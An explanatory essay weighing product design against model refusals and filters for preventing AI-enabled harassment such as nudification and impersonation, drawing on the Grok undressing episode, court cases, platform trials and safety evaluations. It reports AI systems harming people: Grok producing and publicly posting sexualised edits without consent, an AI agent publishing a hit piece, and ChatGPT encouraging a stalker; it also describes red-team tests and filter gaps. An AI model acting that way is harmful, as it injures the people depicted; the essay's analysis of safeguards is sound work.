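# Product design or model refusals: which does more to prevent AI-enabled harassment

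## How AI harassment works and where a product can stop it

AI-enabled harassment is the use of generative AI, software that produces images, text, audio or video on request, to humiliate, sexualise, impersonate, threaten or pursue another person. Its best-known form, the sexualised fake image, is older than today's chatbots. In December 2017, Reddit users ran a face-swapping model to make nude pictures of famous women. In December 2025, users of the social platform X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and girls in photos, and Grok posted the results in public. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, compare the two episodes and see the same gendered pattern in both. Early fakes usually took several source images, specialist software and skill, while the current tools that Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) describe in *There is nothing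 fake about the harm* need one photograph and a few minutes.

People who want to prevent this abuse disagree about where to act. Some focus on the product's affordances, meaning what its design makes possible and easy, such as editing a stranger's photo with one click. Others focus on the model and want better refusals and filters. In a refusal, the model itself declines a request because of its training or instructions. A filter is a separate classifier that blocks a request before generation or an output after it.

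### The main forms

Even the wider category, technology-facilitated gender-based violence, has no legal or universally agreed definition, according to UNIDIR's *Tech-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026), a factsheet from the UN's disarmament research institute. The factsheet uses UN Women's broad definition, which covers any act that digital tools assist, aggravate or amplify and that is likely to cause physical, sexual, psychological, social, political or economic harm. In the studies that Flynn and colleagues cite, estimates of how many adults have experienced sexualised deepfake abuse range from 1.8% to 14.1%, probably in large part because the surveys asked different questions.

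Sexualised edits of real photos get the most attention. Nudification means altering a photo of a clothed person so that they appear undressed. The result is a kind of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers real or synthetic sexual or intimate images made or shared without the person's consent. If the person is a child, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether or not AI produced it. People disagree about what counts as "intimate". Many laws cover only explicit material, but AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, also counts bikini edits and the removal of a Muslim woman's hijab as abuse.

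Impersonation doesn't require an image generator. James Florence harassed more than a dozen women over 16 years, and a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. He programmed at least three chatbots with one woman's name, picture and personal details. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and disclosed how to find her, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). He also encouraged pile-ons by posting fake nudes beside home addresses and urging viewers to spread them. Some of his victims still hear from strangers.

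Abusive text ranges from insults to tailored threats. *How AI Is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls* (Cerise, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) reports cases of AI composing threatening messages from a victim's own words and data. Abuse can also occur without anyone requesting it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), a first-hand account, describes an attack by an AI agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) whose instructions contained nothing malicious.

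The last form is help with stalking or pile-ons. Brett Dadig pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women, and his indictment detailed how he relied on a chatbot's advice while doing so (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts*). The indictment alleges that the chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged him to keep up his threat-filled podcast and visit more gyms to find women, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*. The chatbot's output never reached the victims, who experienced only Dadig's conduct.

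### Creating an image and publishing it

Making a harassing image and publishing it are separate harms, and a product can prevent either without the other. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) divides the abuse into four acts: creating, sharing, threatening to create and threatening to share. Of the 15 Australian victims interviewed, nine reported creation, eight sharing, eight a threat to create and seven a threat to share.

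A threat to share AI nudes can harm the victim before anyone else sees them. Joshua Stilman made AI nudes of a social media influencer from her public photos and told her in private messages that he would send them to her nearly 100,000 followers if she stopped replying. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, according to *Commerce Township man pleads guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, 2026). Victims in the Australian interviews often described the fear of exposure as being as consequential as exposure itself. The study covered 15 people, whom a recruitment company found in mid-2024, so it can show that this harm exists but not how common it is.

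Publishing a fake image adds further harm. Copies spread and can't be recalled, and the victim has to persuade employers, relatives or police that the picture is false. One woman's manager had followed a fake OnlyFans page in her name and thought it was her side job. A company that keeps its outputs private therefore removes a large part of the harm, but a blackmailer still has an image to threaten the victim with. For this reason, AI Forensics argues that European criminal law should apply before an image has reached many people.

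### The layers of a product

A layer is a point where a company can intervene between the making of a model and the harm to a person. Ding and colleagues map 11 categories of technology behind AI-generated NCII, including search engines, advertising platforms, web hosts and payment processors. Most of these categories lie outside any single product. The nine layers below are those closest to the product, ordered from the model outward.

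1. Training data. A developer can leave sexual images, or images of children, out of the material from which a model learns. DeepNude, an undressing app of 2019, could not produce images of men because its training set held only women. Deliberate filtering works less cleanly. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*, used a child wearing glasses as an ethical stand-in for CSAM and found that when a few pictures of children slipped through the filter, users needed only a few more queries to get the image. They see limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones, which anyone can download and retrain.
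2. Trained refusals. A developer can train the model to decline certain requests.
3. System prompt. A company can rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request. Grok's told it that "teenage" or "girl" need not imply underage, as Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, points out. Companies can also silently reword the user's own request before the model receives it.
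4. Input and output filters. A company can check the text, the uploaded photo and the finished image, and block any of them. OpenAI, in its 2026 safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.5, describes checks at all three points.
5. Invocation and upload. A company can decide who may call up the AI, from where, and on whose photos. Tagging a chatbot under a stranger's post, for instance, spares the user the trouble of saving the photo and uploading it elsewhere. Such small steps, costs and delays are friction: they make an action less easy without forbidding it.
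6. Access and payment. A company can require an account, an age check or a subscription.
7. Default visibility and distribution. A company can choose who sees an output if the user changes no setting, and how widely the platform then spreads it. Grok's replies on X were public by default, while a standalone chatbot shows its answer to one person.
8. Reporting and removal. A platform can take an image down after someone reports it. In the United States the Take It Down Act has, since May 2026, given platforms 48 hours to do so.
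9. App stores. Apple and Google can refuse to carry an app, or threaten to drop it unless its maker changes one of the layers above.

The same component can work at two layers of a product. Salvaggio observes that Grok's image recogniser labelled some pictures as not safe for work and hid them behind a click, and that the company could have used the same detection to stop them from appearing at all.

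Users can usually reach the same model through several surfaces, such as a public account, a button in the feed, an app, a website, or a developer interface. The first five layers can differ from one surface to the next, except where the restriction is built into the model itself. When X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers in January 2026, free users could still reach the model through other surfaces.

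### An accounting formula

The layers become easier to compare if one writes down what they act on. For one surface over a fixed period:

abusive outputs seen = users × attempts per user × share of attempts that succeed × audience per output

"Users" means everyone with access, so attempts per user is an average that includes the great majority who never try. The result is a count of views, and a company with several surfaces has to add up the counts from each.

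Training data, trained refusals, the system prompt and filters affect the share of attempts that succeed. Invocation and upload affect the number of attempts per user. Access, payment and app stores affect the number of users, while default visibility, distribution and removal affect the audience per output. Product design therefore affects three factors and the model's safeguards one, but this count doesn't show which prevents more harassment. The factors multiply, so reducing the success share to zero would bring the total to zero.

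A feature that makes abuse easier can outweigh better refusals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose users of an image tool make 1,000 abusive attempts a day and 90% succeed, producing 900 abusive images. The company then improves its refusals until only 10% of attempts succeed, but in the same month it launches a one-click editing button that raises attempts 14-fold. The 14,000 attempts now produce 1,400 abusive images a day, 56% more than before. The better refusals cut the success rate to a ninth of what it was, so any feature that raises attempts more than ninefold outweighs them. To hold the total at 900, the company would have needed to cut the success rate to about 6.4%. If the old tool showed each image to one person and the new button posts it where 50 people see it, daily views rise from 900 to 70,000.

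The factors also affect one another. A user who meets a refusal may try again. If each try had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 tries would give about the same 90% chance that one try gave before. Retrying that often would annoy a bored user but wouldn't bother an angry one much. Visibility can also affect attempts, since some of the perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed wanted their friends' applause.

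The formula leaves out what abusers would have done anyway. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which covers misuse of AI assistants in general, proposes a model that includes it. The developer first estimates the risk without the assistant, based on how long it takes to cause harm and how willing novices are to spend that time. The developer then estimates the risk with the assistant and its safeguards, and counts only the difference. For harassment, the corresponding problem is displacement, where abuse moves to another tool or surface when a company restricts one. A company can reduce its own count of abuse to almost nothing while victims notice less change than that count suggests.

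### What "main lever" can mean

The "main lever" could mean the layer that most reduces the volume of abuse. If so, the formula is the right guide, and the main lever is whichever layer changes its factor by the largest multiple. This will vary by product. A tool that already refuses nearly everything has little to gain from lowering the success share further, and one that publishes nothing has little to gain from limiting the audience.

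It could also mean the largest effect on harm per victim, which the formula measures badly because it treats all views as equal. One man in the Australian study sent altered images of a former partner to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to another group that included her adult daughter. That audience was much smaller than a public feed's, but he chose it for the damage it would do. Default visibility settings would not have stopped him, because he picked the viewers himself, but a model's refusal to alter the images would have if he had no other tool.

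The remaining sense is robustness against determined abusers, which depends on who the abusers are. Several of the ten perpetrators described starting without much thought. One searched on Google, clicked on a site from a list and uploaded the picture; another did not think about what he had done until he got home. Friction might well have stopped them, though people explaining their own abuse have reason to make it sound casual. James Strahler, who pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking and to publishing AI forgeries, was far more determined. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, 2026). If any one company had refused him, required payment or hidden his outputs, he would have had dozens of others to try.

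## The case for product design as the main lever

People who put product design first think that most abusers, unlike James Strahler, act on a whim with whatever tool is closest. They reason that the number of attempts therefore depends on how easy an attempt is. They also argue that an image becomes harassment when someone posts it in the victim's own thread. They add that a model cannot tell whether the person in a photo consented, but a product can include a question about consent. Their final argument is that outsiders can check a product's limited number of design choices, but not the endless number of possible prompts.

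Imran Ahmed is chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, quote Ahmed as saying that nudifying tools existed before Grok but never had its "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". They also report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, whereas Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within nine days. The comparison is rough, because a video takes more work than a still image and because producing so many images also required a model that would comply. Ahmed seems to accept the second point, since he also blamed Musk for "deploying AI without safeguards" in a statement that LexisNexis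 carried. His argument is best read as a claim that design made a permissive model far more harmful, not as a case against refusals.

In *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, a letter of 5 January from the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) recalls that in August 2025 xAI's image generator was part of a standalone app that "included friction for using real photos". By the new year, Grok's account on X would undress anyone in a posted photo, on command and in a public feed. Winters attributes this to "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company rather than to an AI gone rogue. But the federation had already led fifteen groups in asking for an investigation of the standalone app in August, so it evidently didn't think the friction made the app acceptable.

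### Ease and the casual abuser

Research on trolling gives some support to the premise that abuse is mostly opportunistic. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues had participants join a simulated online discussion. Participants were more likely to troll if they were in a bad mood or saw other people's troll posts, and the two together doubled the probability. On a large news site, mood and the surrounding discussion also explained trolling better than a user's history of trolling did. This fits the Australian interviews, in which several perpetrators said they had started without much thought.

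If ordinary people abuse others on impulse, a small obstacle at the right moment ought to prevent some of it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the best test of this, a six-week randomised trial that Twitter, now X, began on 26 February 2021. A classifier scored English-language replies just before users sent them. The first time it flagged a user's reply as offensive, Twitter randomly assigned that user to a treatment or control group. The treatment group saw a screen that displayed their reply and let them send, edit or delete it, while the control group saw no prompt. The trial enrolled 219,052 people, half in each group. In an earlier check, outside annotators had judged 95% of a sample of flagged replies toxic, so most of the prompts probably appeared on toxic replies.

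The prompts reduced offensive replies by 6.4%, from 6.20 to 5.80 per user. Total replies didn't change significantly, which suggests that the prompts didn't drive people out of conversations. Users sent 69% of the flagged replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a hand-coded sample of 100 revisions, only 37 were less offensive than the original, while 23 changed nothing of substance and 18 disguised a swear word with asterisks or something similar. Twitter's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021), its evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, gave a more favourable figure, with 34% of people revising or dropping a reply when prompted. That figure presumably includes revisions that only disguised a swear word.

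Part of the effect lasted beyond the first prompt. 12.9% fewer people in the treatment group than in the control group wrote a fifth flagged reply. Replies from other users were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9% against 3.1%). But users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Twitter employed all three researchers and paid for the work, though the effect they report is modest enough that this isn't a major worry.

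The trial also provides evidence on whether the abuse was "opportunistic". Repeat offenders wrote most of it, although 63% of all the users wrote only one flagged reply in six weeks. In the control group, the one-time offenders wrote only about 30% of the flagged replies, while the 9% of users who wrote five or more accounted for about 34%. (Both shares are calculated from the published counts, which appear to include at most two flagged replies per user per day and so probably understate the heavy users' share.) But the repeat offenders weren't necessarily determined to abuse others. People who went on to write many flagged replies revised or cancelled their first one about as often as everyone else did.

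A 6.4% reduction would cut 1,000 abusive attempts to 936, a much smaller drop than better refusals produced in the earlier hypothetical example. A classifier also decided who saw the prompts. Twitter was in effect testing a filter with a very mild consequence, so the result isn't evidence for design alone.

Later trials found effects of a similar size. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a Reddit tool that compares a draft with a community's rules and can warn the writer or block the post. In a randomised trial of 97,616 people in 33 communities over 63 days, reports of their posts fell by 9.4%. Submissions fell by 13%, but the number of posts that survived for 72 hours rose by 5.8%. Many of the rules had nothing to do with abuse (one required a question mark at the end of a title), so the trial is stronger evidence that guidance changes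 what people post than that it protects anyone. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) describes an experiment on an independent social platform in which prompts that encouraged curiosity lowered toxicity scores by roughly a tenth on an odds scale, from an already low level. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Instagram has adopted warnings much like Twitter's.

Talking to abusers afterwards has a weaker record. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had recently posted toxic content to have a rehabilitative conversation with a chatbot. The experiment, which involved 893 people, found no significant change in their toxic behaviour over the next month. A trial of that size could easily miss a 6% effect, so the result doesn't establish that interrupting people as they post works better than trying to persuade them later.

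Friction has much larger effects when it hides content. In September 2018 Reddit "quarantined" r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist community, and in June 2019 it did the same to r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump community with many racist posts. Both stayed open, but visitors had to click through a warning, and Reddit removed them from search results and its page of popular posts. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 85 million posts and compared each community with 100 others. The arrival of new users fell by 79.5% at r/TheRedPill and by 58% at r/The_Donald. Existing members of r/TheRedPill posted about half as much as before, while those of r/The_Donald kept posting at about the same rate. The level of misogynistic or racist language did not change much in either community.

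Reddit chose the communities and the dates, so these estimates are less reliable than those from a randomised trial. The pattern still fits the design argument, because casual visitors stayed away while committed members kept their habits. Motivated abusers tolerate much more inconvenience than a warning page. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) counted 16,876 requests for nudified images on the message board 4chan, of which only 22.6% got a response.

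All of these studies concern things that people write or read, not AI-generated images. Someone who decides not to post one insult can type another a minute later, but a person with no editing skills who loses a one-click undressing button can't make the picture by hand. Removing the button might therefore prevent a much larger share of attempts than Twitter's prompts did, though how much larger depends on how many of those people would switch to another tool.

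### Publication under the victim's own post

A reply on X appears beneath the original post, where the victim's friends, colleagues and followers already look, so the abuser needs no audience of his own. One woman whose picture Grok had altered replied publicly, "Immediately delete this", according to Conger and colleagues. The harassment experts they consulted considered the spread of the images on X unique for its public nature and scale.

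There is good experimental evidence that hostile comments affect more people than the person they address. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) varied the comments beneath Facebook posts for a racial justice organisation, in an experiment that reached about one million American users. Opposing comments raised reactions, further comments and link clicks by 15% to 43% compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made readers' attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation. The effects may differ in size for a fake nude, which isn't a political argument. But the experiments suggest that a hostile reply can harm the person who wrote the post by drawing more people into the thread and changing what they think.

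Platforms can let users close that space to strangers. In 2020 Twitter tested a setting that lets users accept replies from everyone, only from people they follow, or only from people they mention. O'Brien, in *New Twitter settings allow users choose who can reply to their tweets*, reports the company's main finding that the setting prevented an average of three potentially abusive replies for each potentially abusive "retweet with comment" it added. So about a third of the abuse moved elsewhere on Twitter, and the rest seems to have stopped. Unwanted direct messages didn't increase, and 60% of the people who used the setting didn't need to mute or block anyone, according to the press release in Zawya's *Twitter launches new conversation settings*.

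This result is more encouraging for the design argument than the one from the prompts, but the evidence is weaker. The figures are Twitter's own. Users chose the setting themselves, and Twitter told Parliament that those who had reported abuse were three times more likely to use it. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a platform limited replies for everybody. Twitter never tried that. Its *New conversation settings coming to a Tweet near you* shows that "everyone" remained the default.

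Less evidence supports limits on resharing. WhatsApp lowered its limit on forwarding a message to five users at a time. de Freitas Melo, Coimbra Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, estimated the effect with an epidemic model and data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. In their simulations, the limits slowed misinformation considerably but didn't stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups. Slowing the spread of an image only postpones the harm to a victim unless the platform removes the image in the meantime.

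Keeping AI outputs private by default protects victims from an audience, but it also makes the abuse harder for victims, the press and regulators to discover, a drawback that the design argument tends to overlook. *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal*, published by Indicator, which covers digital deception, quotes an abuser who was annoyed that so many people were using Grok publicly under women's posts. He feared they would ruin it for everyone and thought it "should be done in private groups". Because Grok's images were public, researchers could count them and governments could react within days.

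### What a model can know about consent

Suppose a woman and her colleague each upload the same photo of her and ask for the same bikini edit. If the model receives only the photo and the request, its inputs are identical, so no training can make it help the woman and refuse her colleague. Some people do request such edits of themselves. According to Indicator, a sizable part of Grok's visible output in January 2026 seemed to come from adult-content creators who asked it to undress them in their own pictures. Musk had also posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

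Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about the limits of AI, make a general version of this argument. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard research centre, summarises their thesis as "AI safety is not a model property". They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In their view, an abuser can withhold the context that makes a request harmful, leaving the model without the information it needs to decide correctly. Other branches of engineering already start from context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while work on frontier AI typically considers risks that don't depend on a specific use.

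A product has more information than the model does. X records which account posted a photo and which account tagged the bot. It could allow edits only when the two accounts are the same, or ask the poster for permission. Either check would stop the easiest form of the abuse, in which a user tags the bot directly under a woman's post. But the checks wouldn't prove that the person in the picture consented, since people post pictures of their friends, and an abuser can save a stranger's photo and repost it as his own. Doing better would require a way to identify the person and ask them, as likeness-permission systems attempt to do.

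The consent argument is weaker than it first appears for nudification. A company can train its model to refuse every request to undress a recognisable real person, whether or not that person consented. Creators who want such edits of themselves would lose a convenience, but that is a small loss compared with the harm the refusals would prevent. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong at the model and others at the system or the context of deployment, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. Refusing to undress people looks like a good candidate for a model-level safeguard.

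Consent matters more for edits that are usually innocent. A picture of two people kissing, or of someone in a hospital bed or a prison cell, may be a joke between friends or part of a campaign against an ex-partner. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for much ordinary editing. A product that required permission from everyone depicted would have a similar problem, because no politician would approve a hostile cartoon and few people would track down the strangers in the background of a holiday photo. A narrower rule that applied only when someone used the AI in a reply to another person's post would restrict satirists much less, because they could still make the picture elsewhere and publish it under their own names.

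### Defaults, and whether outsiders can check them

Most people never change a default setting, so the company that chooses it largely decides how exposed they are. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) notes that an abusive partner who sees that a victim has tightened a setting may take it as a sign of distrust and escalate the abuse. A protective default spares the victim from having to make a visible change.

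The most detailed evidence on private defaults comes from a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies. *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes internal documents about whether Instagram should make teenagers' accounts private by default. The plaintiffs chose the quotations, Meta maintains that such lawsuits "misportray our company", and no court has yet tested the allegations at trial. According to the plaintiffs, Meta estimated that a private default would eliminate 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. Meta's growth team expected the change to lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year, and in April 2020 the company decided against it.

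According to the same documents, 0.08% of young users had turned on an opt-in tool against comments and messages from strangers. When Instagram later preselected the private option for teenagers at sign-up, eight in ten accepted it, according to Instagram figures relayed by SWGfL, a British online-safety charity. The two numbers concern different tools and aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so wide that the default probably explains much of it.

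It's less clear that the default reduced abuse. In March 2021, Meta launched a weaker version than its researchers had proposed. New users under 16 saw a screen with the private option preselected and could pick the public one with a tap. One employee complained internally that the change had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", meaning the company's measures of misconduct. That July, 13% of the 13- to 15-year-olds in an internal survey reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram within the past week. This doesn't show whether the change worked, since existing accounts kept their old settings. But because Meta launched a weaker version, the 5.4 million figure remains a forecast about a product it didn't launch at the time. Meta didn't apply private defaults to all teenagers until the end of 2024.

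Privacy also has drawbacks for the people it protects. One of the teenagers in *A Necessary Evil* (2026), an interview study, lost many followers after an account change and found this really disappointing. Meta's researchers made a similar argument when they openly defended the old defaults within the company, saying that limits on contact from strangers would also prevent new users from making friends. This drawback is real even if, as the plaintiffs allege, Meta's leadership had already made its decision when it asked for a rationale.

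Instagram is also a useful test of the claim that outsiders can check a product's design. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), its current Teen Accounts should be private by default, and people who don't follow a teenager shouldn't be able to see or interact with the teenager's content. After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the 53 safety features between March and July 2025 and found that 64% were either trivial to get around or no longer available. Meta contests criticism of this kind. According to TIME, when a separate survey found that teenagers were still receiving unwanted messages, many apparently from adults, the company called the report "deeply subjective".

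The audit supports the claim in one respect, because outsiders could test the features without access to Meta's code or models and got definite answers. Checking whether a stranger can call up a chatbot under someone's photo would be even easier, since it takes two accounts and a few minutes. But 53 features is not a short list, and a simple rule can depend on a complicated system. In 2021 Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. According to the plaintiffs' brief, its staff discovered in February 2022 that adults still sent half of the message requests to teenagers. The block didn't cover users whose age Meta couldn't predict, senders who had stated no age, or senders outside the United States who claimed to be teenagers. The rule was a design choice, but its effectiveness depended on the model that predicted users' ages.

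## The case for model refusals and content filters as the main lever

People who put refusals and filters first argue that if an AI system never produces an abusive image, nobody has to limit who sees it, and a blackmailer has nothing to threaten his victim with. Salvaggio thinks xAI could have prevented such images, since Grok "could easily refuse to harass women".

This argument matters most for private abuse. Joshua Stilman made his threats in private messages, so rules about public replies or default visibility would not have affected him. A model's refusal to make the fake nudes would have hindered him, at least until he found another model that would make them.

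A refusal can also apply wherever users reach the model, while a company has to change product settings separately for each app or website. After X restricted Grok's public account in January 2026, Grok's own website still produced sexualised images, according to AI Forensics.

Refusals can be more selective than product restrictions. When OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora 2, it restricted all image uploads that showed a photorealistic person, according to the system card *Sora 2*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks and safeguards. The restriction affected stalkers and people who wanted to animate their own portraits equally. A model can instead refuse requests to undress someone in an image while still letting everyone change the background.

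The remaining argument is that almost any interface becomes an abuse tool if the model behind it complies. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 155 face-swapping services in which 70% complied with requests for nude images and 30% had some kind of guardrail. In such cases, a refusal can be useful even if a determined attacker could get around it. AI Forensics notes that Grok's users got their images with simple, direct requests, which even a basic safeguard might have stopped.

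### How a system screens an image edit

Suppose a man uploads a photo of a colleague and asks an AI system to show her in her underwear. Several safeguards could stop him, and developers put some in place long before he asks. AI Forensics calls these early measures "moderating behavior", as opposed to "moderating content" while the system is in use.

Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX image models, starts with the training data. It removes several categories of nude and pornographic material, along with known CSAM that it identifies with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that without this filtering, a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture.

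The next step is safety fine-tuning, which is further training that suppresses particular concepts or teaches the model to decline particular requests. Black Forest Labs does several rounds of it, covering both pictures made from text and edits of uploaded photos. A fine-tuned model may refuse openly, or it may ignore the instruction, crop the image or obscure part of it. Mai and colleagues warn that ordinary editing functions can bring back nudity that developers thought they had trained out of a model.

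When the man sends his request, the system adds a system prompt to it, which can list tasks to refuse. Salvaggio considers these instructions useful but easy to break. The system may also silently rewrite the request to improve the picture or remove illegal content.

In ChatGPT, the man would be talking to a chat model that calls a separate image tool. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the chat model is the "first line of defense" and can decline to call the tool. In 2023, OpenAI was already combining such refusals with classifiers that check the request, as its *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows. Its newest image system uses a language model to compare the request with company policy before generation begins, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. OpenAI calls this an "upstream refusal", although it is a separate check that doesn't involve the image model.

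The system then examines the uploaded photo. In the 2025 version, OpenAI compared every upload with a database of known CSAM, reported confirmed matches to the US clearing house for such material and banned the uploader's account. A classifier also sorted each photo into one of three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. At launch, OpenAI didn't allow edits to photos in the last group.

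OpenAI tested this classifier on nearly 4,000 images. It recognised 99% of the photorealistic people and labelled 97% of the photorealistic children correctly. But one in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, and it labelled only 78% of the adults correctly. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children, so some young-looking adults couldn't edit their own photos. That seems like a reasonable tradeoff for protecting children, but it shows that even apparent age, which is at least partly visible, is hard to classify.

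A harmless photo and a harmless instruction can together produce an abusive image. The newest OpenAI system therefore analyses them together for malicious edits. If the request passes, a safety model examines the finished image and can block it before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how well its image and prompt filters work separately and together. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts written to elicit forbidden content of all kinds, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The image filter would have caught 87.3% of the 685, and the prompt filter 77.2%. Together they would have caught 96.1%, missing 27 images. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 20, so they had some tendency to miss the same images.

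OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, which it had trained to turn abusive requests into acceptable pictures. Only 6.7% of that mode's images broke the rules, compared with 22% in the standard mode. However, the filters caught a smaller share of the forbidden images (87.5%) than in the standard mode, presumably because the training had already eliminated the easy cases. As a result, 0.8% of all the images were both forbidden and undetected, compared with 0.9% in the standard mode. Better training made very little difference to how many forbidden images got through, since the filters stopped most of the extra ones that the standard mode produced. It would matter much more in a product with weak filters or none.

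### How often current systems refuse

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the most direct test on harassment. In January 2026, nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another to Grok's chatbot and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, telling it that the people in the photos had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. In 17 of those 45, the reporters had also said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round about two weeks later, Grok produced 29 images from 43 requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical request.

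The gap between the four products in the reporters' test is good evidence that the model's safeguards are important. All four let a user send a photo to a chatbot and get a private reply, so differences in default visibility or in how users call up the chatbot can't explain much of the gap. The test was small, and the reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. They also couldn't always establish why Grok hadn't complied, and it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

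Academic benchmarks cover many more requests but fewer that resemble harassment. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 660 images with nine instructions each, giving 5,940 requests in 11 risk categories. Some instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, while others asked for a less harmful or more harmful image. The study recorded whether each system returned an edited picture, not whether the picture was harmful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of the requests with harmful intent, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 81.6%. Both companies now offer newer models.

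The wording of the instruction affected whether the models blocked a request far more than the image did. When the instruction was harmful, the safety of the original image made almost no difference. When the instruction was neutral, Gemini blocked only 24.2% of requests to edit unsafe images and GPT 22.4%. A moderation tool gave two of the harmful instructions identical scores, yet GPT blocked one every time and allowed the other in a third of cases. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words triggered the blocks.

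For nudification, sensitivity to the text is mostly desirable, because the photo is usually innocent and the instruction reveals the intent. Weak sensitivity to the image matters more when the uploaded picture is itself abusive, for instance when someone wants to sharpen a leaked intimate photo. Sexual images were the exception, however. Averaged over all instructions, GPT allowed edits of 60.4% of the safe images in the sexual category but only 14.8% of the unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to mature nudity classifiers, which companies have used for over a decade.

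*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test and got worse results. Its 6,802 risky scenarios included editing tasks in which the photo and the instruction each looked harmless alone. Three AI judges rated the outputs, and their scores closely matched human ratings. GPT-5 produced harmful results in 29.0% of the editing tasks and Gemini 2.5 in 51.6%. For text-only tasks, the rates were 6.2% and 36.4%, so both systems had weaker safeguards for images than for writing. The scenarios covered many kinds of harm, so none of these percentages is a rate for harassment.

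OpenAI's own figures for its latest system are much better. The two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5 let through 1.09% and 1.41% of prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The rates were 0.52% and 1.04% for sexual content, and 1.69% and 2.54% for abuse. These percentages fit test sets of only 193 sexual and 118 abusive prompts, which would mean between one and three missed images in each case. OpenAI also wrote the prompts and the policy and supplied the automated grading. The newer models are probably safer than the ones in the academic tests, but these numbers don't show how much safer.

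The law also limits what researchers can test. Mai and colleagues report that the United States has no exemption for researchers who want to test whether a system can produce CSAM or NCII. England and Wales created a defence for authorised testers in 2026, but it is not yet in operation. Public refusal rates therefore tend to cover milder material than the images that do the most harm.

### Whether a refusal follows the model

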